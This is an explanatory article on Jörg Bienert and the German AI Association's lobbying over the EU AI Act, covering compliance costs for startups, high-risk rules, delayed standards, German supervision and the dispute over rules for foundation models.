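# Jörg Bienert and the German AI Association on the EU AI Act

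## Who Jörg Bienert is, whom the association represents, and what the AI Act does

Jörg Bienert is a German software entrepreneur who helped found the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband e.V.) in 2018 and led it until November 2025. The association lobbies for AI startups and smaller companies. While he led it, the European Union drafted, negotiated and adopted the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence, and the association criticised the drafts. Its *Position Paper on the EU AI Act* warned that the law as then drafted "will seriously negatively affect the European AI ecosystem" and could put European companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, including American ones.

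### From ParStream to the association

Bienert holds degrees in computer science and electrical engineering from RWTH Aachen, according to his biography on the Berlin Science Week festival's website. He began at the insurer Gerling, managed telecoms consulting at Accenture and was chief operating officer of Framfab, an e-commerce company. He then partnered with Mike Hummel in two companies, Empulse and ParStream. Empulse built portals and advised on software. At ParStream, Hummel was chief executive and Bienert was chief technology officer.

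ParStream sold an analytics database that compressed and indexed records so that customers could filter billions of them in near real time. It needed so little hardware that it could run close to the machines producing the data. Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, gave the example of an energy company with thousands of wind turbines, which could store and query sensor readings near the turbines and adjust each one as the wind changed, without first sending all the data to a central server. In October 2015, Cisco announced that it would buy ParStream, as Burt (2015) reported in *Cisco Buying IoT Analytics Company ParStream*. The company was based in Cologne according to Cisco's announcement, but in Silicon Valley according to Bienert's later biographies.

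After the sale he became a partner and executive at Alexander Thamm GmbH, a German consultancy for data science and AI. His profile on the company's website, *Jörg Bienert*, also lists his chairmanship of the association and a seat on an economics ministry advisory board for young digital companies.

The association was founded in March 2018. Three months later it had more than 50 member companies, a board of three (Fabian Beringer, Bienert and Rasmus Rothe) and a first programme, KI Bundesverband's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), which more than 40 members wrote as volunteers. In three of the programme's nine points, the association demanded funding: at least €5 billion a year in extra public and private finance for AI startups and smaller companies, €1 billion a year for high-risk research across Europe, and another €1 billion for projects between AI companies and established industry.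 Other points concern research, education, open data and public awareness. The programme also deals with law, three years before the AI Act was proposed. The association complained that the unclear effects of the EU's data protection regulation made European AI companies less competitive. It asked for rules that expire unless renewed, and for "sandboxes", where companies can try out products under looser or supervised conditions. The AI Act later took up the sandbox idea. Munich Startup's *AI Federal Association presents 9-point plan* names Bienert as chairman in 2018 and lists members of five parties, from the Christian Democrats to The Left, on the association's political advisory board.

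Bienert held the post for more than seven years, with his title given as either president or chairman. KI Bundesverband (2021) presented him as president after the November 2021 board election. He was still president in May 2024, when he submitted the *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des KI Bundesverbandes* (Bienert, 2024) to the research committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. In April 2025, KI Bundesverband (2025) quoted him as chairman on the new government's coalition agreement. The members elected Rothe to succeed him in November 2025, for a term that runs to 2028, as KI Bundesverband (2025) announced on 28 November.

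Bienert very probably became a deputy managing director of the association in November 2025, but sources differ on his title. A conference's speaker page, Rise of AI's *Jörg Bienert*, calls him "Co-Managing Director", while the association's entry of 29 June 2026 in the German parliament's lobby register, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), names only one managing director, Daniel Abbou. The press release on Rothe's election explains most of the difference. It says that Bienert, the outgoing chairman, and Vanessa Just, the outgoing finance director, moved into operational jobs as deputy managing directors. The register entry does not list Bienert among the people with authority to represent the association or those who lobby for it directly. His absence proves little, because Just is missing too, although KI Bundesverband's *Nach Satzungsreform* (2026) had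 given her the deputy's title two weeks before. Whether Bienert still holds the job is less certain, since T-Systems' *Jörg Bienert*, an author page, says only that he co-founded the association and mentions no other post there.

According to the same page, he is also managing director of LEAM GmbH (Large European AI Models), which grew out of an initiative of the association, and leads the SOOFI consortium. Soofi's *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models* describes SOOFI as a consortium of German research institutions and startups that is training a family of open European models.

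### Members, money and interests

The association has grown about twelvefold since its first summer. Its first entry in the lobby register, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), lists 393 members for August 2023. The entry of June 2026 lists 635 for the end of May 2026, of which 569 are companies or other organisations and 66 are individuals. In a press release of mid-June 2026, the association gave a slightly higher figure of more than 650 companies.

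The association's fee income and lobbying spending are small by the standards of industry lobbying. In 2025 members paid between €180,001 and €190,000 in fees, or roughly €300 each, and fees were the association's main source of income. It spent between €70,001 and €80,000 on lobbying, the equivalent of one full-time post, and reported no gifts and no public grant above €10,000.

Those figures leave out a subsidiary. The association wholly owns a non-profit company, the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz, whose staff lobby for the same aims from the same address. The subsidiary's register entry, a second *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* from the Deutscher Bundestag (2026), reports another €70,001 to €80,000 for lobbying in 2025 and another full-time post. If the two entries count different money, the two organisations spent about €150,000 in total. The subsidiary also lists public grants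 first among its sources of income. The association campaigns for public spending on AI, but its own entry does not show that its subsidiary is partly funded by public money.

For most of its history, the association admitted companies that develop AI. The assembly that elected Rothe also amended the statutes to admit companies with an in-house AI department of at least ten full-time staff. The first to join under this rule, in June 2026, included the engine maker Deutz and the retailer Tchibo. Bienert said nearly everything he said as chairman before they joined. Companies like these will often buy AI systems as well as build them, and the AI Act treats buyers and builders differently, so the association's view of the law may shift.

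Bienert's employers had a stake in the law throughout. KI Bundesverband's *Board of Directors* describes the board as entrepreneurs who serve without pay, so they earn their living elsewhere, in practice from AI. Alexander Thamm GmbH, where Bienert was a partner while he was president, was a member of the association in 2018, and the company's founder helped write a chapter of the association's first programme. By 2024 Bienert had moved to Merantix Momentum. Falling Walls' *Joerg Bienert*, a conference page, lists him as the company's Chief Customer Officer and as chairman of the association. Merantix Momentum's *Client Partner (m/f/d)* explains that the company sells AI services to other businesses and belongs to the Merantix group, which Rothe co-founded. Rothe would later succeed Bienert as head of the association.

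Members of the present board have specific business interests in the AI Act. Annika von Mutius runs Empion, a recruitment technology startup, and the Act classes much recruitment software as high-risk. Andreas Blattmann co-founded Black Forest Labs, which develops image models, and represents European model development on the board. Robert Kilian, who heads the association's work on regulation, is chief legal officer of the legal AI company Noxtua and founded a company that tests AI systems. A testing company could well gain customers from strict rules, so the board members do not all have the same interests.

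The association's claims about the Act may still be right, since people who build recruitment software know better than most what a documentation duty costs them. But their cost estimates need checking against figures from people who will not have to pay.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is modelled on European product safety law. A company must show that a lift or a medical device meets certain requirements before selling it in the EU. The Act extends this approach to software and sorts AI systems by what people use them for.

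The AI Act bans a few uses outright, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and, except for medical or safety purposes, software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils.

High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones. They carry most of the law's obligations and have drawn most of the complaints from business. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as certain machinery or medical devices. It is also high-risk if it serves a purpose on a list that covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (credit scoring, for example), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only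 performs a narrow procedural task, but the company must document that judgement. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The Act also sets lighter transparency duties. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has to label it. The Act imposes few requirements on most other software, such as spam filters.

What a company owes depends on its role. The *provider* develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its own work. Take a startup that sells software for ranking job applicants. The startup is the provider of a high-risk system, and a factory that buys the software to sort applications is the deployer. Before the first sale the startup must:

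- run a process for finding and reducing risks over the system's whole life, and check its training and test data for errors and bias;
- write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and give the deployer usable instructions;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- set up a quality management system, assess whether the product conforms to the law, and register it in an EU database.

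For most uses on the list, including recruitment, the provider carries out that assessment without an outside inspector. It can also use harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that translate the law's general wording into engineering practice. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents.

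The factory has far fewer duties. It must use the software according to the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs and tell its workers about the system. Public bodies and some private deployers, including those that score credit, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. If the factory puts its own brand on the software or substantially modifies it, the factory becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Those duties matter most to the association because its members mostly develop AI.

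The Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. An American rival selling the same recruitment software to the same factory faces the same rules. An argument that the Act handicaps European companies therefore has to rest on their size or their heavier dependence on the European market.

The Act mostly regulates AI by its use, which is a poor fit for general-purpose models. These are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, so their developers cannot know every use in advance. The Act therefore sets separate rules for them. Providers must document each model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes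 when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their providers must also test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. If a startup builds recruitment software on another company's model, the startup is responsible for its own system and the developer is responsible for the model.

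These model rules were added late. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate chapter for general-purpose models. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, settled its position in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT. The European Parliament followed in June 2023 with duties for what it called foundation models. Negotiators from the three institutions reached a deal in December 2023 in closed talks known as the trilogue. Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The date of any criticism of the Act from these years therefore matters, because a complaint about the 2021 or mid-2023 text may concern a provision that the final law changed or dropped.

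The 2024 text of the AI Act set staggered dates for compliance after entry into force: February 2025 for the bans, August 2025 for general-purpose models, August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and August 2027 for high-risk systems in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025, the month Bienert gave up the chair, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk dates as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws.

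## Compliance costs for startups and the rules for high-risk systems

The association's complaints about the Act's high-risk rules changed little from 2021 to 2026. It said the rules covered too many products, were too vague for a small company to apply, and were too expensive for a startup to comply with. Most of its figures came from one survey.

### The 2021 response and the 2022 survey

On 6 August 2021, the association and six other national AI associations responded to the Commission's proposal in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act*. The seven groups welcomed the idea of regulating AI according to risk. They gave no cost figures, but objected that the definition of AI covered almost any software, that small companies would struggle to assess their products without guidelines, and that the rule on training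 data was unrealistic because even a representative data set can be misleading.

On some points they wanted a stricter law. They asked for a wider ban on biometric surveillance, and they warned that a company could escape the rules by building a prohibited or high-risk product without the techniques that the draft defined as AI. They thought startups should be free to test products in their own sandboxes, without a supervisor, and should comply in full once they had found a market.

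The association's managing director, Daniel Abbou, later made the cost argument to the Bundestag in writing. He doubted that startups could afford to assess their own systems, and thought only large companies could pay outside experts to do it. Most of the listed high-risk uses need no outside assessment, so the concern about paying experts applies to fewer companies than it seems to.

In December 2022, appliedAI, a Munich-based initiative that promotes the use of AI, published its *AI Act Impact Survey*. It designed the questionnaire and distributed it with the help of the association and its counterparts in five other countries. 113 startups and 15 venture capital firms responded.

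The startups largely agreed with the Commission on the cost per company. Of the 63 that answered the question, half expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000, which appliedAI gives as the Commission's range, and nearly 20% expected to pay more. But between 33% and 50% of the startups thought their main product would be high-risk, while the Commission had assumed 5–15% of AI systems would be. If the startups' share held for the whole market, the total cost would be between two and ten times what the Commission had planned for.

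The survey's result probably does not hold for the whole market. The startups classified themselves under a draft of the Act, and about a third had not looked at the Act before. appliedAI gave them guidance but conceded that it could not tell how well they understood the criteria. It also asked about each startup's flagship product rather than all AI systems in use. The invitations went out through associations that were campaigning to change the draft, so worried companies had more reason to reply. Bienert co-signed a foreword warning that Europe would lose its innovative power in AI if the debate about regulation was unbalanced.

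The share of startups considering giving up AI or leaving the EU was 16% according to the summary, but about 12% according to the main text. The figures probably differ because startups could choose several answers and gave 142 in total, so 18 answers would be 16% of the startups but 13% of the answers. About another 16% expected the Act to help their business.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study by the appliedAI Institute, avoids the problem of who chose to reply to a survey. It used a language model to classify the riskiest product of each of 628 German AI startups, though missing product details limited how much of the work could be automated. The study concluded that the Act's impact is "broader than often assumed" and urged the EU to revisit its assumption about the high-risk share. So the association was probably right that the Commission's figure was too low. The prediction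 that investors would leave has less support. In 2022, 73% of the investors surveyed expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive, but the appliedAI Institute has so far found no sign that compliance costs have affected the startups' funding.

### The case for the trilogue

*Towards the finish line*, a position paper the KI Bundesverband published in July 2023, contains the association's demands for the trilogue. Some concern foundation models, and the rest concern high-risk systems and who can afford to build them.

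The association first addressed the definition of AI. Parliament's text covered any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The association feared that this would include rule-based spreadsheets, and proposed limiting the term to systems whose model is trained on external data. That would exclude a spreadsheet with hand-written formulas, but not a simple trend line that an analyst fits to last year's sales. It would also create the gap the association had warned of in 2021. The law would cover a bank that rejected loan applicants with a trained model, but not a rival that did so with a hand-written points system. In any case, a broad definition by itself costs most companies little, because the heavy duties apply only to high-risk uses.

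The German AI Association called it excessive to treat whole fields such as education and employment as high-risk, and wanted to narrow the list to areas such as critical infrastructure and essential services. Its example was retorio, a member company that trains employees by video and analyses their behaviour. Retorio would face the full set of duties even if a customer used the product only to teach staff about compliance. However, software that assesses how individual employees behave can affect their careers.

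A third objection concerned products that other EU laws already cover, such as medical devices. The association asked lawmakers to delete such products from Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. This would have changed little for medical devices, which came under the Act mainly through the annex on product safety law. But the underlying worry was real. One healthcare startup told appliedAI in 2022 that certifying its software for predicting brain pressure would cost €300,000 to €400,000 under the existing medical device rules, after a wait of about a year. Most of the burden it described came from those rules, but it could not estimate what the AI Act would add and was considering moving to music software instead.

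Bienert argued in the foreword that American and Chinese technology companies had already secured their lead and would cope with any regulation. He wrote that they would even ask for more, because it gives them "additional barriers to entry and a defensible moat".

The mechanism is plausible because a quality management system costs a small company nearly as much to set up as a larger one, so the cost takes up a smaller share of revenue as a company grows. €200,000 is a fifth of revenue for a startup that earns €1 million, but negligible for Google. Tina Klüwer of K.I.E.Z., a Berlin centre for AI startups, reported in the same paper that German AI startups had three employees on average. At that size, even €160,000 comes to more than €50,000 per employee.

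This advantage comes from size, though Bienert presented it largely as one that foreign companies have. Small American startups that sell in Europe have the same problem, and a large German manufacturer with an established quality department has the same advantage as an American one. He also gave no example of a large company that had gained customers because a rival could not comply. The association could also have chosen better evidence for its case. It singled out documentation and record-keeping as a drain on small companies, but the startups in its own survey had rated those duties as manageable and found data governance and risk management much harder.

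The association asked for public money to help startups comply, investment funds reserved for European AI companies, training and ready-made templates. It also wanted duties to be proportionate to a company's size. The Council had already proposed exempting microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, from the quality management duty. The association liked the aim but thought the exemption useless in practice, because startups intend to grow and would have to build a quality management system anyway.

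That is a fair point about a company with nine employees and a funding round ahead of it. The same objection applies to nearly every rule that depends on size, including the ones the association was asking for. A gradual scale would reduce the problem, but the association did not propose one.

### The robot sensor and the human comparison

The most detailed example in the paper came from Alexander Thamm, founder of the consultancy where Bienert had been a partner. His company was developing a 3D sensor system for robots in warehouses and in-patient care. It detects people, objects and liquids near the robot and triggers a safety response if necessary. EU machinery law already treated such a sensor as a protective device, which would also make it high-risk under the AI Act. By Thamm's account, he would have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including technical documentation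 for an outside audit, and would need a conformity assessment under each law. He expected costs to rise significantly for a product meant to make work safer, but gave no figure.

Elsewhere in the paper, the association proposed a general test for cases like this, under which the law should not treat an AI system more strictly than a person doing the same task if the system poses no more risk. The idea has some merit. If robots with this sensor injured fewer patients than hospital porters with trolleys do, a rule that kept the robots out for a year would cause injuries, and a regulator who looked only at the robots' failures would miss them.

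The test is hard to apply to the sensor, however. It is unclear whether to compare the sensor with the porter whose trolley the robot replaces or with a colleague who walks beside the robot and watches for obstacles. A hospital's realistic alternative may instead be a conventional safety sensor without AI. Even if everyone agreed on the porter, Thamm's engineers would still need test data, logs and documentation to show how often the system misses a patient on the floor or a puddle in poor light, which is much of the work the test was supposed to spare them.

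Comparing average risk also leaves out how widely a single fault can spread. A distracted porter hits one person, while a fault in the sensor's software is present in every robot that runs it. A recruitment program exactly as biased as the average recruiter would pass the association's test, but an applicant whom one recruiter treats unfairly can try another company, and that helps less if both companies use the same program. The comparison is a good way to decide whether a product is worth having, but a poor way to decide which products need checking, because it assumes we already know what the check would find.

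### The final Act and the association's change of tone

The Act agreed in the trilogue partly met several of the association's requests. Its definition of AI depends on whether a system infers how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, such as a spreadsheet with hand-written formulas. Employment and education stayed on the high-risk list, but systems that pose no significant risk are exempt. The association had welcomed the idea of such an exemption in principle but called Parliament's definition of "significant risk" circular. Medical device makers remain subject to both the Act and medical device law, but they may include the AI checks in their existing risk and quality management. The Act left out the human comparison, but it gave microenterprises a simplified form of quality management and smaller companies priority access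 to sandboxes.

When the German government hesitated to approve this text in January 2024, the association did not push for rejection, although it had spent six months describing the draft as a threat to European AI and still disliked the definition of AI. KI Bundesverband (2024) warned on 26 January that failure to pass the law might do greater collateral damage, because the European elections and the formation of a new Commission could leave companies uncertain for months about introducing AI products. The statement does not quote Bienert.

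Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March. The association (KI Bundesverband) called it a compromise with acceptable elements and again criticised the definition and the high-risk requirements in its statement *Plenarabstimmung des AI Acts im Europaparlament* (2024). In his part of the statement, Bienert called for the same standards of implementation across Europe. He warned in the German version against Germany going it alone while other countries applied laxer standards, but in the English version against differing implementation anywhere in the EU. The German wording is closer to a plea for leniency at home. The 2021 response already contained the same demand for consistency, asking that no member state gain an advantage through lower sanctions or easier audits.

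### Late standards and the postponement

In 2023, the association preferred harmonised standards to detailed legislation because it considered them a flexible and proven way to set safety requirements. But it doubted that Europe could write the standards and apply them uniformly within the planned two-year transition, which was its most accurate prediction that year. It asked the Commission to request the standards immediately and to involve industry experts.

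By March 2026, the standards that the association had welcomed as the flexible option had themselves become a barrier for small companies. That month Robert Kilian, the board member responsible for regulation, told the Bundestag in his *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kilian 2026) that about 35 standards were still in development, less than five months before the high-risk rules were due to apply. He did not think more time alone would solve the problem, because small companies could hardly implement so many standards whatever the deadline, and buying a full set could cost a five-figure sum. They also had little say in the content, because membership fees, travel and experts' time kept them off the committees.

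Companies had asked for a two-year pause in an open letter in July 2025. Under the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025, the high-risk rules would have applied six or twelve months after the standards became available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to the standards and kept the latest dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, delays the rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems on the list of high-risk uses and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance more expensive than expected. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the regulation does not postpone the rules again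 if the standards are still missing.

The EU published the amendments in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline. Startups that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary, which left those that had bet on a delay better off. The situation was close to the kind of uncertainty the association had warned about in January 2024.

Delaying the new requirements also has a drawback for the public, because more high-risk systems will be exempt from them. A provider that puts a system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

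The amendments also address several of the 2023 complaints. All small and medium-sized companies, up to 250 employees, can now use the simplified quality management previously reserved for microenterprises, and some other relief extends to slightly larger companies. A startup can therefore grow much larger before it reaches the threshold the association objected to.

Thamm's sensor benefits from a different change. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's annex on product law. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, lawmakers write the AI requirements into the product law itself. In principle, a manufacturer no longer needs separate assessments for an AI safety component and the whole machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. This largely resolves Thamm's complaint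 about duplicate procedures, but the Commission must still add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The sensor also still counts as a "safety component" under a narrower definition of the term, which excludes AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient, because it exists partly to spot hazards.

Medical devices stayed in Section A. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which of the Act's duties it can limit for these devices because product law already gives equal protection.

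Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, published in November 2025, recommends this move from Section A to Section B more generally. The study's policy brief reports general support for sorting AI by risk, along with complaints about high compliance costs and redundant documentation. Two of its three authors, Kilian and the law professor Philipp Hacker, had contributed to the association's 2023 paper, so it is hardly independent of the association.

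The argument against splitting the rules by sector is that product laws predate the problems AI creates. Machinery law, for example, developed around injuries such as crushed hands and safeguards such as emergency stops. The European Union justifies a general AI law by the risks AI brings to any product, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, opacity and new openings for attack. If each sector has its own version of the requirements, some versions may be weaker. A sectoral approach suits Thamm's sensor, but a startup that sells the same vision system to factories, hospitals and carmakers may have to learn several sets of rules.

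### Supervision in Germany

Each member state had to name authorities to enforce the Act, and Germany did so late. Its implementing law, the KI-MIG, came into force on 29 July 2026. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as energy and telecoms, the main supervisor and the contact point for companies (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Specialist authorities still supervise their own fields, as BaFin does in finance. The German states supervise AI used by their own public bodies, unless they delegate this to the Bundesnetzagentur.

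The association had fought over that last point. KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), a briefing to members on the draft, described a "16-Länder-Problem" (sixteen-state problem) in which a startup with an AI product for schools might have to negotiate with sixteen authorities. Kilian put it more carefully in his testimony, saying that the startup would formally answer to one authority, but schools in different states might pass on different demands from their own authorities. Bienert had worried in 2024 that countries would apply the Act differently, and by 2026 his association had the same worry about German states.

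Kilian welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur and a rule that lets a company test a high-risk system in real conditions if an authority does not respond to its plan within 30 days. He asked that state authorities be required to justify any departure from a common interpretation, and that companies be able to get confidential advice before formal procedures begin. He also wanted the sandbox team to be separate from the inspectors, so that companies would not fear attracting scrutiny by taking part.

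Kilian also wanted a larger regulator. The draft provided 43 posts, while Spain's AI agency had about 55 people for a much smaller industry. To support his case, he estimated that 20–40% of the AI systems that companies use could be high-risk, citing the 2022 survey among other sources. The association had earlier used the same survey to argue for a narrower law.

The Bundestag's digital committee accepted part of this. According to its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the committee's amendments of 10 June provide for a joint committee of federal and state authorities, let the agency's coordination centre offer training and non-binding guidance on its own initiative, and extend the 30-day rule to AI in regulated products. They do not include the duty to justify departures, the confidential advice procedure or an automatic increase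 in staff.

Among the opposition parties, the far-right AfD objected to the law's 43 new posts and €49 million a year in extra costs, while the Greens found its supervision too weak and short of resources. The Left wanted the government to oppose any delay or weakening of the AI Act in Brussels.

The committee also added a review of how the new authorities work, due within 18 months of the law taking effect, or by the end of January 2028. The rules for listed high-risk uses will have applied for about eight weeks by then.

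## Rules for general-purpose models and warnings of catastrophic risk

For most of 2023, the association's main disagreement with lawmakers was over general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. A single language model can summarise recipes and rank job applicants, so lawmakers had to choose between placing duties on the company that trains it and placing them only on the companies that put it to a risky use. The association argued for regulating the uses. By the end of the year it also wanted some duties for model developers, because many of its members build on models that other companies have trained.

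### Parliament's Article 28b

Proposals for these models ranged from leaving them out of the law to giving them a separate status, as Muller (2023), in *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, told German members of parliament. The Council wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and settle the details later. The European Parliament chose a separate status. Article 28b of its June 2023 text would have applied to every foundation model, whatever its size, and required the developer to:

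- assess and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts;
- check the training data, particularly for bias;
- keep the model safe, secure and reliable throughout its life, and have independent experts review the tests;
- write technical documentation and meet requirements on energy use.

Developers of generative models would also have had to tell people they were dealing with AI, guard against illegal output and disclose copyrighted training material.

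The law professor Philipp Hacker, who contributed to the association's July paper, had analysed an almost final version of this text in May. Hacker (2023), in *Stellungnahme*, called it a step in the right direction but objected to the risk assessment, which in his view effectively treated every foundation model as high-risk. He argued that developers would spend money on risks that might never arise, while the company that knew the application was better placed to deal with real ones. He also thought a developer that had trained a model on 20 million images could not check the copyright status of each.

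Hacker criticized Article 28b but still wanted the law to bind developers to some extent. He proposed minimum standards for all large generative models, high-risk duties only for models in specific high-risk uses, and a requirement that companies along the supply chain help each other comply.

### Labels, an open letter and an outline

In a press release on 14 June, the day of Parliament's vote, the association accused Parliament of an unfounded and disproportionate fear of a new technology (KI Bundesverband, 2023). Its managing director, Daniel Abbou, warned that high compliance costs and liability risks would endanger European foundation models and help only large American companies. Bienert's own quotations in the release concern the definition of AI and the high-risk category.

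As an alternative, the association proposed a general duty to label content made by generative AI. A label is easy to add and helps someone who wants to know whether a photograph is real. But it would not help a bank that builds a credit-scoring product on someone else's model, because the bank already knows that the output comes from AI. The bank needs to know how the developer trained the model and where the model fails.

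Later that month, Bienert and Abbou signed an open letter on behalf of the KI Bundesverband, alongside more than 150 business leaders from companies such as Siemens, Airbus and Deutsche Telekom. Rothe signed for Merantix, and Hacker signed too. The letter called for European technological sovereignty. The signatories predicted that innovative companies would leave Europe and investors would withdraw their capital if the law heavily regulated foundation models regardless of how they were used. They also thought countries with the most capable language models would have a decisive competitive advantage. Most signatories, including the three founders of the French model developer Mistral, represented European companies, but Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at the American company Meta, also signed.

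The letter was less hostile to regulation than its reputation suggests. The signatories accepted that it was essential to examine transparency in development, labels and safety tests before release. They wanted the law to set broad principles and a specialist EU regulator to apply them, adjusting the details as the technology changed. The letter does not claim that industry self-regulation would be enough, although Krempl and Hahn summarised it that way in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*.

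That design would have been quicker to update than a statute, but small companies would have had to plan around rules that a regulator could keep changing. The association had been complaining since 2021 that the Act was too vague for small companies to apply.

Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's negotiators, replied that an "aggressive lobby of a few" was hijacking serious companies, and that the draft required only transparency. His description understated Article 28b, which also required developers to reduce risks and involve independent experts.

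The July position paper, *Towards the finish line*, went into more detail. The German AI Association outlined separate duties for developers of foundation models and for companies that use them commercially. Developers would:

- meet "reasonable" transparency and data governance requirements;
- test their models on critical issues, possibly with benchmarks that a certification authority designs and supervises;
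- give authorities documentation on request, for example on data sources and safety measures;
- add disclaimers and document cybersecurity tests according to EU standards.

The association wanted commercial users to have high-risk duties only if they deliberately put a model to a high-risk use. For example, a company that built an invoice reader would not take on the duties of a recruitment software provider just because the underlying model could also rank applicants. Commercial users would also have lighter impact assessments and consistent rules where several laws apply, but they would have to explain the model's limits to end users. Developers of free open-source components would be exempt from liability for other companies' commercial use of them.

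The association's outline could have been stricter on testing than the final Act, because it applied to foundation models in general, while the Act requires safety evaluations only for models with systemic risk. The idea is strange in a paper that calls Parliament's approach disproportionate, and the November statement does not repeat it.

OpenAI's lobbying also went against Bienert's claim that large technology companies would ask for more regulation. Krempl and Hahn, citing *Time* magazine, reported that the company had successfully lobbied to weaken parts of the draft. A large company may prefer not to have a rule even if it can cope with it more easily than its smaller rivals can.

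### Aleph Alpha and super.ai

The July paper quoted two companies that wanted different things from the law. One was Aleph Alpha, which trained its own language models in Germany. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, called Article 28b an "inappropriate upstream shift of responsibility". He argued that a developer could not reduce risks, assess bias or prevent unlawful content without knowing what customers intended to do with the model. He also considered it virtually impossible to comply with copyright law worldwide.

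Andrulis had a point about intended use, since a model that confuses two medicines is a minor nuisance in a crossword app but a danger in a hospital. But he also wanted to pass on to customers some work that only a developer can do. For example, he linked environmental impact to the infrastructure of the companies that use a model, although the developer decides how to train it and how much electricity that takes.

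Super.ai sold a platform that extracted information from documents, such as who must pay an invoice and by when. The platform combined the company's own models with open-source and purchased ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Sina Youn, an engineer at super.ai, wrote that the company could only hope OpenAI would comply with the Act on time. She asked whether super.ai would have to stop using the model if it suspected that OpenAI had not complied, and who would be liable. In the worst case, she expected the company to fall back on its own models, which might be weaker, and give up its plans for staff and funding.

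Youn described super.ai as a deployer. Under the final Act it would normally count as the provider of its own platform, but the heavy duties would apply only if it sold the platform for a use such as sorting job applications.

The interests of these two members conflict. If the law requires little of Aleph Alpha, customers like super.ai have to find out for themselves how a model behaves. They can test its answers but cannot inspect its training data, and hundreds of customers may repeat the same tests. Strict requirements, however, would make a young European developer pay for work that OpenAI can afford much more easily.

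### The statement of 30 November

By November, governments had joined the dispute. Germany, France and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for developers of foundation models, Parliament insisted on legal duties for all of them, and the Commission had offered a compromise. A week before the last scheduled negotiation, the German AI Association (2023) issued a four-page statement that tried to represent both groups of members.

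The association agreed with the three governments that the law should stay close to product safety regulation and concentrate on high-risk applications. It opposed obligations that would force European developers to reveal trade secrets or pay prohibitive costs. On copyright, it wanted developers to have to show only that they complied with existing law.

The statement then departed from pure self-regulation. The association asked for a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for a clearly defined set of developers. It also supported the part of the Commission's compromise that required model providers to inform the companies building on their models. The July outline had provided for documentation only to authorities, on request, which would not have answered Youn's questions.

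The statement's best argument is that a lack of documentation could favour the largest developers. A hospital supplier that cannot see how a model was tested cannot estimate its legal risk. It may give up on the product or buy from a developer rich enough to promise to cover its customers' legal costs. A documentation duty could therefore help Aleph Alpha win customers, although it would also cost the company money. The association did not estimate either effect, but this is a more persuasive account of how market power grows than the claim that every extra duty helps big technology companies.

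The association also complained that negotiators were confusing "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI". In a footnote to the same statement, it treated "general purpose AI models" and "foundation models" as synonyms.

### Ranking models by training compute

As part of the compromise, negotiators were considering stricter rules for a top tier of models, identified by training compute. The association rejected this outright as impractical and inflexible. It also criticized the idea of a class of models with inherent "systemic risk" while there was no clear and future-proof way to define one.

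Engineers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations, the threshold adopted in the final Act.

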